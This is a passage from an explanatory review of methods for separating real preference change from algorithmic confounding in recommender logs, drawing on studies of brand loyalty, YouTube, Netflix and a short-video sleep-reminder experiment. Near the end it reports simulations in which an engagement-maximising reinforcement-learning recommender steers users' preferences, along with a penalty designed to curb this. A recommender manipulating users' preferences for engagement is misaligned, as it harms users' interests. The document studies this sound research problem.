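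The two shortcuts can still be useful as rough lower and upper limits. In simulations without loyalty, both gave estimates close to zero, so a clear gap between them is a sign of loyalty. The limits failed in simulations where buying a brand made people less likely to buy it again, and a similar effect could easily occur with news stories or comedy clips.

The correction assumes that each household's behaviour has settled into its long-run pattern. This is reasonable for households buying margarine, but not for someone who joined a video app last week. Her record starts with her first use of the app, but she arrives with tastes formed elsewhere, and the app starts adapting to her immediately.

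### Health plans and hurricanes

Two other studies rely less on assumptions about how tastes vary, and both found less state dependence than the standard methods.

Pakes, Porter and colleagues (2021), in *Unobserved Heterogeneity, State Dependence, and Health Plan Choices*, studied a subsidised health insurance exchange, where people often keep the same plan from year to year. They allowed each person to have a separate fixed preference for each plan, without assuming how these preferences are distributed. They then inferred the cost of switching from who changed plans when the plans' features changed.

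For example, suppose a woman leaves plan Y for plan X, then returns to Y a year later, after X's monthly premium has risen by $30 more than Y's. If how much she likes each plan hasn't changed, it cancels out when the analyst combines the two decisions. The $30 change was enough to justify switching twice, so the cost of each switch can't exceed $15 a month. Real choices are noisier, so the method uses *moment inequalities*, which require conditions like this one to hold on average across many people. They generally narrow the switching cost to a range. Pakes and colleagues inferred much smaller switching costs than standard logit and random-effects methods did, a difference large enough to change the predicted effects of a policy.

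Levine and Seiler (2022), in *Identifying State Dependence in Brand Choice*, used fourteen hurricanes that struck the United States between 2006 and 2017 to study people who were pushed into buying a different brand for reasons unrelated to their tastes. Before a hurricane, shoppers stock up on bottled water and popular brands run out. Among the brands that affected households bought, the share that were new to them rose from about 20% to 30%.

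If buying a brand creates loyalty, some of these households should have stayed with the substitute for a while. To test this, Levine and Seiler compared each household's first purchase after the hurricane with its last purchase before it, and each later purchase with the one before. In the main sample of 2,201 households, the rate of repeat choice fell by 7.1 percentage points in the week of the hurricane, relative to a comparison group built from unaffected households. People then went straight back to their usual brands, with a rate of repeat choice over weeks two to five that was 1.0 point above the comparison group's (95% confidence interval −1.0 to 3.3).

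Levine and Seiler also fitted the standard model to bottled water purchases, using Simonov and colleagues' correction. They estimated a γ of 1.23, slightly higher than for margarine. A simulation with that model predicted that repeat choice would be 4.6 points lower in weeks two to five, which is far outside the interval, so the hurricane study would have detected loyalty of that size.

One explanation is that discounts are a poor source of accidental switching. A brand may go on sale at the start of an advertising campaign or while it has a better place on the shelf. If the campaign or the better placement outlasts the discount, people will keep buying the brand without having become loyal to it. Dubé and colleagues' discount test can't rule this out. The standard model may also still get tastes or starting loyalty wrong.

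The hurricane test also has weaknesses. Levine and Seiler inferred that shelves were empty from spikes in sales and brand switching, and they had to assume that hurricanes affect brand choice only by emptying shelves. They checked several alternative explanations, and the result held for households that had not bought in bulk and for those that had bought popular brands. But people may become less attached to a brand they had to take than to one they chose because it was a bargain. The standard model and the simulation both treat the two purchases as equivalent.

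For bottled water, the hurricane result is the more convincing of the two because it requires fewer assumptions. It also casts doubt on positive estimates based on discounts for other products, though it doesn't refute them. Levine and Seiler looked at other products too, but hurricanes caused less brand switching for those products or affected fewer households in the data.

### From bottled water to media

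None of this shows that media leave people's tastes unchanged, because brands of water are nearly interchangeable and most affected households bought a substitute only once, whereas a feed can show someone a new genre every day for months. Longer disruptions may have different effects even in supermarkets. Levine and Seiler cite a study by Figueroa and colleagues of a Chilean earthquake that kept two leading beer brands off the shelves for several weeks. The brands had lower market shares afterwards, which Figueroa and colleagues interpreted as a change in how much people valued them.

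People also have more to learn when they choose media. Dubé and colleagues found little sign of learning among buyers of long-established margarines, but they cite work by Moshkin and Shachar in which learning explained the apparent state dependence in television viewing, where new programmes appear all the time. A viewer who watches one episode and returns for the next may have found out that the series suits tastes she already had. Her choices would show true state dependence, since she would not have returned without seeing the first episode, but her tastes need not have changed.

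The same caution applies to the positive results. Dubé and colleagues point out that a bonus for the last brand bought and a psychological cost of switching away from it predict the same purchases. Someone who keeps a health plan to avoid paperwork has not come to like it more. On a video app, autoplay could produce the same kind of persistence.

On a video app, the closest equivalent to an empty shelf would be a fault that made some clips unavailable for a week. Analysts could check whether viewers went back to their old choices once the clips returned. They would have to hold the recommendations fixed in the meantime. Otherwise, a recommender that learned from clicks on the substitutes would keep offering similar clips, and viewers might keep clicking on them even if their tastes had not changed.

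## Why do logs from a deployed system mislead?

A company that runs a recommender trains a model on users' past behaviour, and the model determines what each user sees on their next visit. Users can respond only to what they see, and their responses become training data for the next version of the model. A supermarket, by contrast, keeps its margarine on the same shelf whatever a household bought last week.

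Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) gave an early account of *algorithmic confounding* in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. This bias arises in logged data because the system used people's earlier behaviour to choose what to show them. A user's tastes affect what she clicks on today. They also affect which clips the recommender shows her, because it chooses them based on her earlier clicks.

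### Three ways to misread a log

Some of the bias in logs comes from users' own choices about what to see, not from algorithms. *A Survey on Causal Inference* (2020) notes, for example, that horror fans supply most of the ratings of horror films, so the average rating is a poor guide to what other people would think of them.

The algorithm also selects who sees what, showing more of a genre to people who already like it. Exposure can therefore appear to change preferences even when it has no effect.

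Finally, an analyst can mistake the system's learning for a change in the user. Suppose a third of users are keen on a genre, the rest are casual, and nobody's preferences change. At launch the app has no data on them and shows everyone ten clips from the genre each week. Keen users click on 60% of them and casual users on 20%, so the overall click rate is 33%. A month later the app has identified the keen users and shows them 18 clips a week and casual users 6. The total number of clips is the same, but the click rate has risen to 44%.

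These two click rates are the same as in the running example, where heavy exposure made people keen and caused the whole difference. Here the difference comes from better targeting by the app. Each keen user's weekly clicks have risen from 6 to 10.8 and each casual user's have fallen from 2 to 1.2, so their tastes appear to be diverging.

Dividing each user's clicks by the number of clips she saw would reveal the mistake only if the recommender got no better at picking clips within a genre. In that case, a keen user clicks on 60% throughout. But recommenders do get better at this, and as the app shows a football fan more of the football clips she likes, her click rate will rise even if her preferences haven't changed.

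### Behaviour can converge when tastes do not

Chaney and colleagues studied the loop in a simulation where tastes could not change. Each of 100 simulated users picked one new item at a time, based on how much they expected to like it and how high the recommender had ranked it. The simulation compared four common types of recommender with a random one and an ideal one that used everybody's true tastes. Chaney and colleagues measured how similar two users' behaviour was by dividing the number of items both had consumed by the number at least one of them had consumed.

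When the recommenders were trained only once, similar users became slightly more alike than under ideal recommendations, but the difference then faded. When the recommenders were retrained at every step, all except the random one made users' behaviour more similar than the ideal one did. This difference grew with each cycle, and users did not get more of what they liked. Those who got the least value from the recommendations tended to be those whose behaviour had converged most.

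An analyst looking at these logs could easily conclude that the users' tastes were converging, but the simulation holds tastes fixed. For the same reason, it can't show how much of the convergence on real platforms happens without any change in taste.

### Picking the wrong model of the user

Analysts usually check a model of users by hiding part of the log and seeing how well the model predicts the hidden part. If a recommender shaped the log, this test gives better scores to models that resemble that recommender.

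Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2020), in *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems*, found a striking case in MovieLens, a widely used set of film ratings. They compared two standard models, BPR and WMF, on how well each ranked the films that users liked (a higher score is better):

| Hidden ratings used for the test | BPR | WMF |
|---|---|---|
| The 4 films with the most ratings (1% of ratings) | 0.695 | 0.418 |
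| The other 3,445 films (99% of ratings) | 0.339 | 0.350 |
| All films together | 0.373 | 0.369 |

WMF did better on 99% of the ratings, but BPR won overall because of four films. This loosely resembles Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within groups disappears or reverses when they are pooled. Here WMF did better in only one of the two groups, but pooling them can mislead in a similar way. To correct for this, Jadidinejad and colleagues score the groups separately and weight each by its share of the ratings, which puts WMF ahead by 0.351 to 0.344.

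MovieLens can't show which model describes users better, since people may have rated those four films so often because they were good. A Yahoo! music dataset is more helpful, because some of its users also rated ten songs chosen at random. There too, one model did better on the usual test and another did better on the random ratings, although by only 0.172 to 0.169. Across 104 models, the ranking from the usual test correlated at 0.62 with the ranking from random ratings, and the grouped test raised this to 0.71. In a smaller dataset about shopping for coats, the correlations were only 0.20 and 0.28, so the grouped test was far from fixing the problem.

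### Inverse-propensity weighting

The standard correction gives more weight to the exposures that were least likely to happen. The *propensity* is the chance that a given user receives a given exposure. If p is a user's propensity for heavy exposure and y is her later click rate, the estimated average click rate if everyone had heavy exposure is

(1/N) · Σ y / p

where N is the total number of users and the sum runs over those who actually had heavy exposure.

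In the earlier example, exposure has no effect, and there are 100 keen users and 200 casual ones. The app gives heavy exposure to 80 of the keen users and 40 of the casual ones, so the raw click rate among heavily exposed users is 0.47. Each keen user in this group gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25, and each casual user a weight of 1/0.2 = 5. The 80 keen users now count as 100 and the 40 casual users as 200, as in the whole population, and the weighted click rate is 0.33. The same procedure gives 0.33 for lightly exposed users, so the false effect disappears.

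*Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* (2024) explains why this weighting works for ratings. Each rating enters the log with probability p and counts 1/p times when it does, so on average it counts once. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues used this idea to train and test recommenders in *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016). They treated a recommendation much as a medical researcher treats a drug that some patients are more likely to receive than others.

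The weights must reflect everything that affects both the exposure and the response. If the analyst doesn't know who is keen and gives every user the average propensity of 0.4, all the weights are equal and the false effect remains. *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) proves that such a hidden influence biases the estimate. "Doubly robust" methods, which combine the weights with a model that predicts missing ratings, have the same bias problem.

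Outsiders rarely know the propensities, so they have to estimate them. Jadidinejad and colleagues did so from how often users had interacted with each item, assuming that each item's propensity was the same for every user. Weighting the usual test with these estimates did not bring its rankings of the 104 models significantly closer to the rankings from random ratings.

Every user must also have some chance of each exposure, a condition called *positivity*. If the app never shows opera to football fans, we can't use weights to estimate how they would respond. Very small chances make the estimate unstable, because a user with a propensity of 0.001 counts as a thousand people. This gets much worse over long sequences of exposures, because the weights multiply.

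### Correcting for the loop itself

Correcting for the algorithm's selection is in one respect easier than correcting for the user's, because a company can look up why its software recommended a horror film but not why a person went looking for one.

*Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) proposes a correction called CAFL, which weights each rating by the inverse of its propensity when retraining the system. In the paper's model of the feedback loop, past ratings affect the next recommendations only through the system's current estimate of what users like. An analyst who knows that estimate and the rule for turning it into recommendations can therefore compute each propensity exactly.

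Many recommenders never show the same item to a user twice, which breaks positivity. CAFL handles this by using the user's response from a time when the app could still have shown her the item. That works only if she would respond the same way at both times. CAFL's causal diagram also has no arrow from recommendations to users' true preferences. Krauth and colleagues suggest adding a model of preferences that vary over time, but the basic version corrects the system's estimates for a user whose preferences don't change.

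In simulations, CAFL predicted ratings better than the same recommender without the correction. Surprisingly, its effect on homogenisation differed between simulations. Krauth and colleagues defined the effect of feedback as the difference between a recommender that learns from responses to its own recommendations and an identical one that learns from responses to random items. In a simulation based on MovieLens data, feedback made different users' recommendations more alike, and CAFL reduced this effect. In a version of Chaney and colleagues' own simulation, feedback made them less alike, and CAFL made them more alike.

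The two papers used different baselines. Chaney and colleagues compared each recommender with an ideal one, so the excess they measured includes any tendency of the model to treat users alike even when it learns from random data. Krauth and colleagues used a comparison that removes the effect of that tendency. Their result suggests that the type of model and the amount of data can matter more than the feedback loop, so an analyst can't assume that feedback always pushes behaviour in one direction.

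### The sleep reminders that kept people up

A field experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms shows how much the loop can matter. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, analysed a campaign in which 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers it was late and they should go to bed.

The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to the campaign, which ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022. Between 1 and 5 a.m., its recommender raised the ranking score of the reminders for these users. The boost stopped once a reminder had appeared in a user's feed, so each user got at most one boosted video. The platform serves the average user about 400 videos a day. Luo and colleagues followed 100,000 users from the campaign group and 100,000 from the control group. A reminder appeared in the feeds of 18.5% of the campaign users and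 2.3% of the control users.

Late-night use rose by 14.75% in the campaign group, and total use rose by 2.18%. If the whole effect came from the extra people who received a reminder, their late-night use almost doubled, a surprisingly large effect for one video of under thirty seconds. People who never opened the app at night during the campaign showed no effect, as expected. Among those who had not used it at night in the week before, late-night use may have fallen slightly, as the campaign intended, but the evidence was weak.

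Late-night use was still 6.9% higher a week after the campaign ended and 3.6% higher after eight weeks. Total use stayed 0.8 to 1.0% higher for six weeks, after which the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

Luo and colleagues attribute this to the recommender, which they argue had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity content. It therefore rarely showed them that content and collected little data that could correct the estimate. The campaign made it show them more. Users responded, the recommender updated its estimates of their preferences, and it kept serving a more engaging feed after the boost ended.

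The feeds did change in the eight weeks after the campaign. Gaming videos made up a 3.9% larger share of recommendations in the campaign group than in the control group, and anime a 2.5% larger share, while videos about books made up a 2.4% smaller share. Types of video that had tended to appear alongside celebrity content before the campaign gained more than others. Live-stream viewing, which the short-video recommender does not control, stayed the same.

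### What lasting behaviour shows

The platform assigned people to the campaign at random, and two months later the campaign group was still watching more at night. An analyst who saw only the usage figures might naturally conclude that the campaign had given that group a lasting taste for late-night viewing.

Randomisation shows that the campaign caused the difference, because the groups were alike at the start. But the recommender could still treat them differently afterwards. After the first week, the campaign group had both a different history and a different feed, and either could have kept their use higher. Persistence alone is therefore poor evidence of preference change on any platform that adapts to its users.

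The experiment doesn't show that people's preferences stayed the same, either. In nearly every category, users in the campaign group also became more likely to watch the videos that the app recommended. Luo and colleagues think the recommender had become better at picking videos within each category. They point out that the increase was spread widely, whereas it would have been concentrated in celebrity-related categories if the reminders had worked like advertisements. Greater interest in the app overall would also produce a widespread increase. Live-stream viewing didn't change, which counts against that explanation, but Luo and colleagues say they can't fully rule it out.

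Other details fit their account less well. The share of celebrity entertainment in recommendations was only 0.6% higher in the later weeks, a much smaller increase than for gaming, which is odd if the main discovery was an unmet taste for celebrities. Their theory also predicts the largest changes among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates followed this pattern, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Alternatively, a few late nights might start a habit of staying up, which would raise late-night use for weeks and fill people's feeds with whatever night-time viewers like.

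A second round of randomisation could separate these explanations. After the campaign, the platform could take a random half of the campaign group, restore the profiles the recommender held of them before the campaign, and stop those profiles from updating. If their late-night use fell to the control group's level, the changed feed was responsible, whereas if it stayed high, the people had changed.

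### Bots that cannot change their minds

Another way to separate the user's influence from the algorithm's is to replace the user with software that has no tastes to change. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) did this in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* to test whether YouTube steers people towards partisan videos.

They took the viewing histories of 125 people from a large American panel, choosing many heavy viewers of far-right content. For each person, four bots watched the same 60 videos in the same order, so that YouTube had the same information about each bot. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in the person's real history. Of the other three, one played the top recommendation in the sidebar, one played a random sidebar recommendation, and one played a random homepage recommendation.

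The bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real person had. The gap was small for people who watched centrist videos and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that what people watch on YouTube mostly reflects their own preferences, and that the recommender, if anything, has a moderating effect.

They also measured how long YouTube takes to respond when a viewer changes. Bots with a far-right viewing history switched to following a moderate user's history. Far-right videos had almost disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90. A person who lost interest in such videos would therefore still see some for a while, and an analyst who inferred her tastes from her recommendations would notice the change late.

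The conclusion about preferences needs some care because the real people had used YouTube before the study recorded them. If earlier recommendations had given someone a taste for partisan videos, the study would count that taste as her own preference. Her recorded history probably also includes videos that YouTube recommended to her. The bots show only how the recommender responds to a given history, so they can't show how years of recommendations affect a person. The results also apply only to desktop viewing after YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, and the bots went through months of viewing in two or three days.

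### Incidental variation at Netflix

Netflix includes some randomness in its recommendations to explore what people like, so two people who look the same to the system may see different recommendations. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) uses this variation among real users to separate the effect of a recommendation from the taste that prompted it.

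They fitted a version of the conditional logit rule to 35 days of viewing by about two million American users:

value of a title = user's present taste for it + bonus if Netflix recommends it

The bonus depends on the title and on how prominently it appears on the homepage. The model calculates the user's current taste from everything she has watched. After accounting for the information the recommender had about the user and the title, the model treats any remaining variation in recommendations as random.

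That assumption could be wrong, so Netflix also ran a randomised experiment. In each of eight groups of about a million users, it made one category of titles, such as films or unscripted shows, more prominent and others less so. Zielnicki and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between where viewers went when titles became less visible and where the model predicted they would go.

Netflix users who are recommended a title are much more likely to watch it than the average user who isn't. One study used a model to break down this gap. About 51% of it exists because the first group would have been more likely to watch the title anyway. Another 7% is the boost that a recommendation would give with any user, and the remaining 42% comes from aiming recommendations at people who respond strongly to them. Anyone who attributed the whole gap in the logs to recommendations would therefore credit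 them with about twice the effect they have.

The check supports the model's account of how recommendations shift viewing between titles, but it does not test whether watching something changes a person's tastes. Zielnicki and colleagues state that they were more interested in modelling how preferences evolve than in separating true state dependence (past viewing changes later preferences) from heterogeneity (people have different tastes to begin with).

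### When the experiment adapts to the majority

Companies usually compare two versions of a system with an A/B test, which assigns users to one or the other at random. Typically, most users stay on the old version while a small group tries the new one. In *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, Zheng and Zhao (2025), who work at the gaming platform Roblox, explain why such a test can give the wrong answer even when the randomisation is perfect.

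The company wants to know what would happen if everyone had the new version. The test shows what happens to a few people who have it while everyone else has the old one. Zheng and Zhao define *algorithm adaptation bias* as the difference between the two effects:

bias = effect measured in the test − effect of a full launch

Testing a new version of a system on a small group of users tends to favour the old version. The new version often learns from data that the old one mostly generated. Creators keep making content that suits the old version, because most of their audience still uses it. Videos or games that need a crowd to take off may never find one in the test group.

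Suppose that heavy exposure makes casual users keen at the usual rate of 0.15 a week only if creators supply plenty of fresh clips. In a test on 5% of users, creators hardly notice the extra demand, and the rate is only 0.08. The long-run keen share in the test group is then 0.08/0.18, or 0.44, which is 0.11 above the share under light exposure. After a full launch, creators would supply enough clips and the share would rise by 0.27, so the test underestimates the change in preferences.

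Treating one group can also affect the other. In the sleep-reminder experiment, the recommender trained on data from all users, so the campaign group's behavior may have changed the control group's feeds. Luo and colleagues expect this made the measured effect too small, though probably not by much, since only a tenth of users were in the campaign.

Zheng and Zhao describe a new thumbnail design that had no clear effect in tests but a positive one after launch, and ranking changes that also looked better after launch. They give no figures, and a comparison made after launch can reflect other changes on the platform, so these cases are at most suggestive. A small test could also be biased in favor of a new version. For example, a version that never tries anything unfamiliar might do well because it still benefits from the old version's exploration.

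One remedy is to train each version only on data from its own users, but this is expensive, and creators still respond to the majority of users. Another is to raise the new version's share of users in stages, up to half, and see whether the measured effect grows. To measure effects on preferences this way, the company would also have to compare groups that had used the new version for the same length of time, because these effects can grow over weeks even if the system does not adapt.

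## How are preference dynamics learned from logs?

An analyst with logs that avoid these biases still has to work out the preference dynamics. Lankireddy and colleagues describe two approaches. Researchers can take a ready-made formula and estimate its few unknown numbers, or train a model to learn the rule from data. A formula needs less data but may not match how preferences actually change. A trained model can fit almost any pattern in the logs, but its accuracy after the system changes is harder to judge.

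### Moving towards what you like

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, studied *biased assimilation*, in which people move towards content they like and away from content they dislike. They describe a person's preferences by a list of numbers p and an item by a list q, both scaled to length 1, so that only their directions matter. The person's rating of the item is p · q, which runs from −1 to 1. After she sees the item, her preferences become

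new p = p + η · (p · q) · q, rescaled to length 1

The step size η determines how far she moves. If η is 0.2 and she rates a clip at 0.50, she would rate it at 0.57 after watching it once, while someone who began at −0.50 would fall to −0.57. Under this rule, each viewing divides the tangent of the angle between p and q by 1 + η, so two exact ratings of the same clip are enough to recover η.

Real ratings are much too noisy for that. A change of 0.07 on this scale is about a seventh of a star on a five-star scale, so the analyst would have to pool data from many viewers and assume their step sizes are similar. In one version of the model, η shrinks over time, so the analyst would also need to know how long each viewer had been using the system.

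Dean and Morgenstern prove that ratings can reveal a person's starting preferences even though every recommendation changes them. The proof assumes that the items shown vary along every feature that matters and that the analyst knows η and sees exact ratings. The result is local, meaning that ratings are guaranteed to distinguish the person's true starting preferences only from similar ones. Dean and Morgenstern leave noisy ratings and how to estimate unknown dynamics to future work.

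Maximising ratings does little to produce the variety this theorem needs. In the model, a recommender can pick any item a person mildly likes and keep showing it, because she will come to love it. The logs would then contain only that item, with its rating rising over time.

### Opinions with an anchor

The Friedkin-Johnsen model, from research on how people influence each other's opinions, assumes that people never entirely let go of their first opinion. Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan (2023), in *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics*, use a version in which the influence comes from a recommender:

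next opinion = α · first opinion + β · present opinion + (1 − α − β) · recommendation

Opinions and recommendations are points on a line, such as a political scale. In one simulation, α is 0.1 and β is 0.7. If a person with those values starts at 0 and the system always recommends 1, her opinion moves to 0.20, then 0.34, and levels off at 0.67. An analyst who could see these opinions could calculate the weight on the recommendation (0.2) from the first step and β from the second.

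However, the anchor α is hard to estimate from short records. Someone with an α of 0 and a β of 0.8 would move to 0.20 and then 0.36, almost the same as before, but she would eventually adopt the recommended opinion completely.

The analyst usually sees clicks and not opinions, which makes this harder. Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2019), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, studied an earlier version of the model in which every article takes the position +1 or −1, and the reader clicks with this chance:

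P(click) = ½ + ½ · opinion · position

After two steps, the two people would have a 67% and a 68% chance of clicking on a +1 article. Roughly 9,000 such users, each deciding once whether to click, would be needed for that gap to reach two standard errors. After ten steps, the chances are 82% and 95%, and about forty users would be enough. Following people for longer therefore helps an analyst estimate an anchor much more than adding people does.

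The analyst also has to follow the same individuals over time. Lanzetti and colleagues give an example in which there is no anchor, each person repeatedly receives the same randomly chosen recommendation, and the recommendations have the same spread as people's initial opinions. Each person ends up with the opinion recommended to them, but the spread of opinions in the population stays the same, so a series of opinion polls would show no change.

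Both models assume that a recommendation influences people whether or not they click on it. In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025), a recommendation directly affects users' opinions only if they click. Otherwise, their opinions depend on their initial opinions and on the people around them. The paper also considers users who click less once they notice that their opinions have drifted too far. An analyst who assumed that people click on what they agree with would mistake this caution for falling interest, even though the users' opinions had moved towards the content.

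### Formulas from psychology

Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, argue that the formulas should come from experiments on people. They write one for each of three effects, where π is the person's preferences, v is the item shown, and γ is the strength of the effect:

- **Mere exposure** (people come to like what is familiar): change in π = γ · (v − π)
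- **Operant conditioning** (people return to what turned out better than expected): change in π = γ · |s| · (sign(s) · v − π)
- **Hedonic adaptation** (people drift back to a baseline): change in π = γ · (baseline − π)

The surprise s depends on how far the person's rating exceeds the average of her earlier ratings, with recent ratings counting for more. (The paper's printed formula for s has the opposite sign, which contradicts its own explanation.)

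Mere exposure and hedonic adaptation together give exactly the Friedkin-Johnsen rule if the baseline is the person's initial preferences. The strength of adaptation is then α, and the strength of exposure is the weight on the recommendation. We therefore can't tell from logs whether someone is stubborn or is getting used to things, since both give the same equation.

Other formulas make different predictions, especially about content that people dislike:

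| Model | Effect of showing a disliked clip | Data needed to estimate its strength |
|---|---|---|
| Biased assimilation | She dislikes it more | Ratings of the same clip before and after viewing |
| Friedkin-Johnsen | She moves towards it, up to a limit | Long individual records under varied recommendations |
| Mere exposure | She dislikes it less | Ratings after different numbers of viewings |
| Operant conditioning | It depends on what she expected | Full rating histories, with good and bad surprises |
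| Hedonic adaptation | None | Ratings over time, including after breaks |

In each case the app should choose some of the clips at random, to avoid algorithmic confounding.

Laboratory studies roughly indicate some of these strengths. In one study that Curmei and colleagues cite, each additional exposure to an unfamiliar product design raised its rated attractiveness by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. When the researchers drew attention to the design's unfamiliarity, the increase was only 0.03 points. An estimate of γ from one setting may therefore be badly wrong in another, even for the same person.

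Curmei and colleagues ran their models in simulation but did not test them against real data. With operant conditioning, the simulated users' preferences kept swinging up and down, a pattern they had not seen in the psychology literature, so the formula may need revising. They leave estimating the strengths of the effects from data to future work. They also note that some recommenders estimate the features of items from user behaviour as well. If users change in the meantime, those estimates may be biased too.

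### Training a network on choices

The 2022 paper by Carroll and colleagues replaces the formula with a neural network but still assumes a conditional logit choice model. The network estimates what a user probably prefers now from everything the app has shown her and everything she has chosen.

Its output is a *belief*, a probability for each possible preference state. The choice model then turns the belief into a prediction about what she will choose next:

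P(next choice | history, options) = Σ P(next choice | preferences, options) · P(preferences | history)

The sum runs over all possible preferences. In the running example, suppose the network gives a user a 70% chance of being keen. The predicted chance of a click is then 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48. If she clicks, training adjusts the network so that it gives users with similar histories a slightly higher chance of being keen. Training fits these estimates by making the recorded choices likely, so it doesn't need labels for who is keen.

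Several beliefs can make the same choices equally likely. If there were also lukewarm users, who click 40% of the time, the network would predict 0.40 both for someone who is certainly lukewarm and for someone equally likely to be keen or casual. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but it did not cause trouble in their experiments. They attribute this to restricting the beliefs to combinations of a few smooth curves.

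To predict the effect of a new policy, the method simulates each user's future:

1. The network reads the user's history and produces a belief about her present preferences.
2. The new policy decides what to show her next.
3. The simulation draws a choice at random, using the probabilities that the belief and the choice model imply.
4. It adds the options and the simulated choice to her history, then starts again from step 1.

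Averaging over many such runs gives the expected preferences at each future time. The dynamics are implicit in how the network's estimate of preferences changes as the history grows, and no step contains an explicit rule for them.

The network has to interpret histories that the new policy would produce but the old one never did. Carroll and colleagues hope that real logs will come from enough different policies to make this possible. If the logs lack that variety, an error in one simulated choice can distort every later step.

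Forecasting from today's users is also a problem because earlier versions of the app have already influenced them. If the old recommender had already made everyone keen on a topic, the forecast would show almost no effect from a new recommender that did the same. The paper therefore trains two more networks. One estimates a user's initial preferences from her later choices, and the other predicts how those preferences would have developed under a different policy.

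### Safe shifts

Predicting how preferences will change doesn't show whether the change is bad. Carroll and colleagues avoid defining good and bad changes. They list a few *safe shifts*, which are ways for preferences to develop that they somewhat trust. Their safe shifts are the two baselines described earlier, the user's initial preferences and the changes that would happen under a random feed. A policy that takes people far from all the safe shifts deserves a closer look.

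The method measures how far a policy departs from a safe shift by valuing the items the user chose under that policy twice, once by her actual preferences at the time and once by the preferences she would have had under the safe shift. The distance is the difference between the two values, summed over time.

They then train recommenders to earn engagement while keeping these distances small. Engagement here means the value of the chosen items under the user's present preferences. Subtracting a multiple of each distance from engagement gives a weighted sum of three values, and the experiments weight them equally:

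score = value by present preferences + value by initial preferences + value by random-feed preferences

Suppose a viewer initially values cooking clips at 1 and political clips at −1, and a feed changes her preferences so that she values political clips at 1. Under a random feed, she would have valued them at 0. Each political clip she picks now scores 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, the sum of her current, initial and random-feed values. If the feed had shown her cooking clips without changing her preferences, each clip could have scored 3.

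The penalty also applies to changes that people welcome, such as coming to love a new kind of music. Carroll and colleagues accept this drawback for the sake of caution. The distance also has a less obvious weakness because it depends only on items the user chose. If a feed made someone lose her taste for opera but never showed her any, the items she chose could have the same value under both sets of preferences, and the penalty would miss the change.

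### A test on simulated users

Carroll and colleagues tested all of this on simulated users, because checking an estimate of preferences requires knowing the true ones. The simulation represents preferences as directions on a circle. Users' preferences start near 130°. At each step, users tend to adopt preferences they expect the feed to satisfy, based on what it has just shown them. Users with preferences near 270° choose more consistently, which makes them easier to satisfy, so a recommender can increase engagement by shifting users' preferences in that direction.

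The data were 10,000 sequences of ten choices each, with 7,500 for training and the rest for checking. On the held-out sequences, the network estimated preferences almost as well as a calculation that used the true dynamics. It also forecast fairly accurately how the population would drift under a random feed, a policy that was not in the training data. The estimates held up when the researchers gave the method a somewhat wrong choice model. Larger errors in the choice model did more harm, but they also made the predictions of choices worse, so an analyst might notice them. (Some errors leave those predictions unchanged, as the scale problem showed.)

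They then compared a *myopic* recommender, which maximises only the next step's score, with one trained by *reinforcement learning*, which plans for the whole sequence. They trained each with and without the penalty. In this comparison the recommenders learned by interacting with the simulated users directly, and the scores use the users' true preferences:

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by random-feed preferences | Total |
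|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the recommender that planned ahead got the most engagement but the lowest total. Users ended up choosing things they would, on balance, have disliked if they had been given a random feed. The myopic recommender moved users towards the same region, but less strongly, so it wasn't harmless in this simulation either.

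The high total for the penalised planner is weak evidence that the penalty is a good idea, because the planner was trained to maximise that total. Plots of users' preferences are more informative, and show that people stayed closer to their initial preferences and to those they would have developed with a random feed. The penalty reduced the planner's engagement by 30%, which Carroll and colleagues describe as slight, though a company might disagree. Oddly, the penalised myopic system earned more engagement than the ordinary one. Carroll and colleagues describe its behaviour as somewhat arbitrary, since it pursues the penalised score without planning ahead.

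### Estimated and true scores

A real company would not know its users' true preferences, and it might not want to experiment on them with a potentially manipulative system. Carroll and colleagues therefore repeated the test using the learned network in two roles: as a stand-in for users during training, and as the source of the preference estimates in the scores. These are the totals for the systems trained by reinforcement learning:

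| System | True total | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised, trained on the simulated users | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Penalised, trained on the simulated users | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| Unpenalised, trained on the learned network | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Penalised, trained on the learned network | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The estimates correctly placed both penalised systems far above both unpenalised ones, which is the most important comparison. But they reversed the order of the two penalised systems, although the paper reports that the estimates kept the systems in the right order. Standard errors were below 0.1, so chance is unlikely to explain the reversal.

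The estimates were less accurate about the size of the effects. For the unpenalised system trained on the network, the estimated total was 7.17, more than double the true total of 3.36. The estimated benefit of adding the penalty was 8.0 points, but the true benefit was 12.2. A company could have used these estimates to choose between the two systems, but it would have underestimated how much damage the worse one did.

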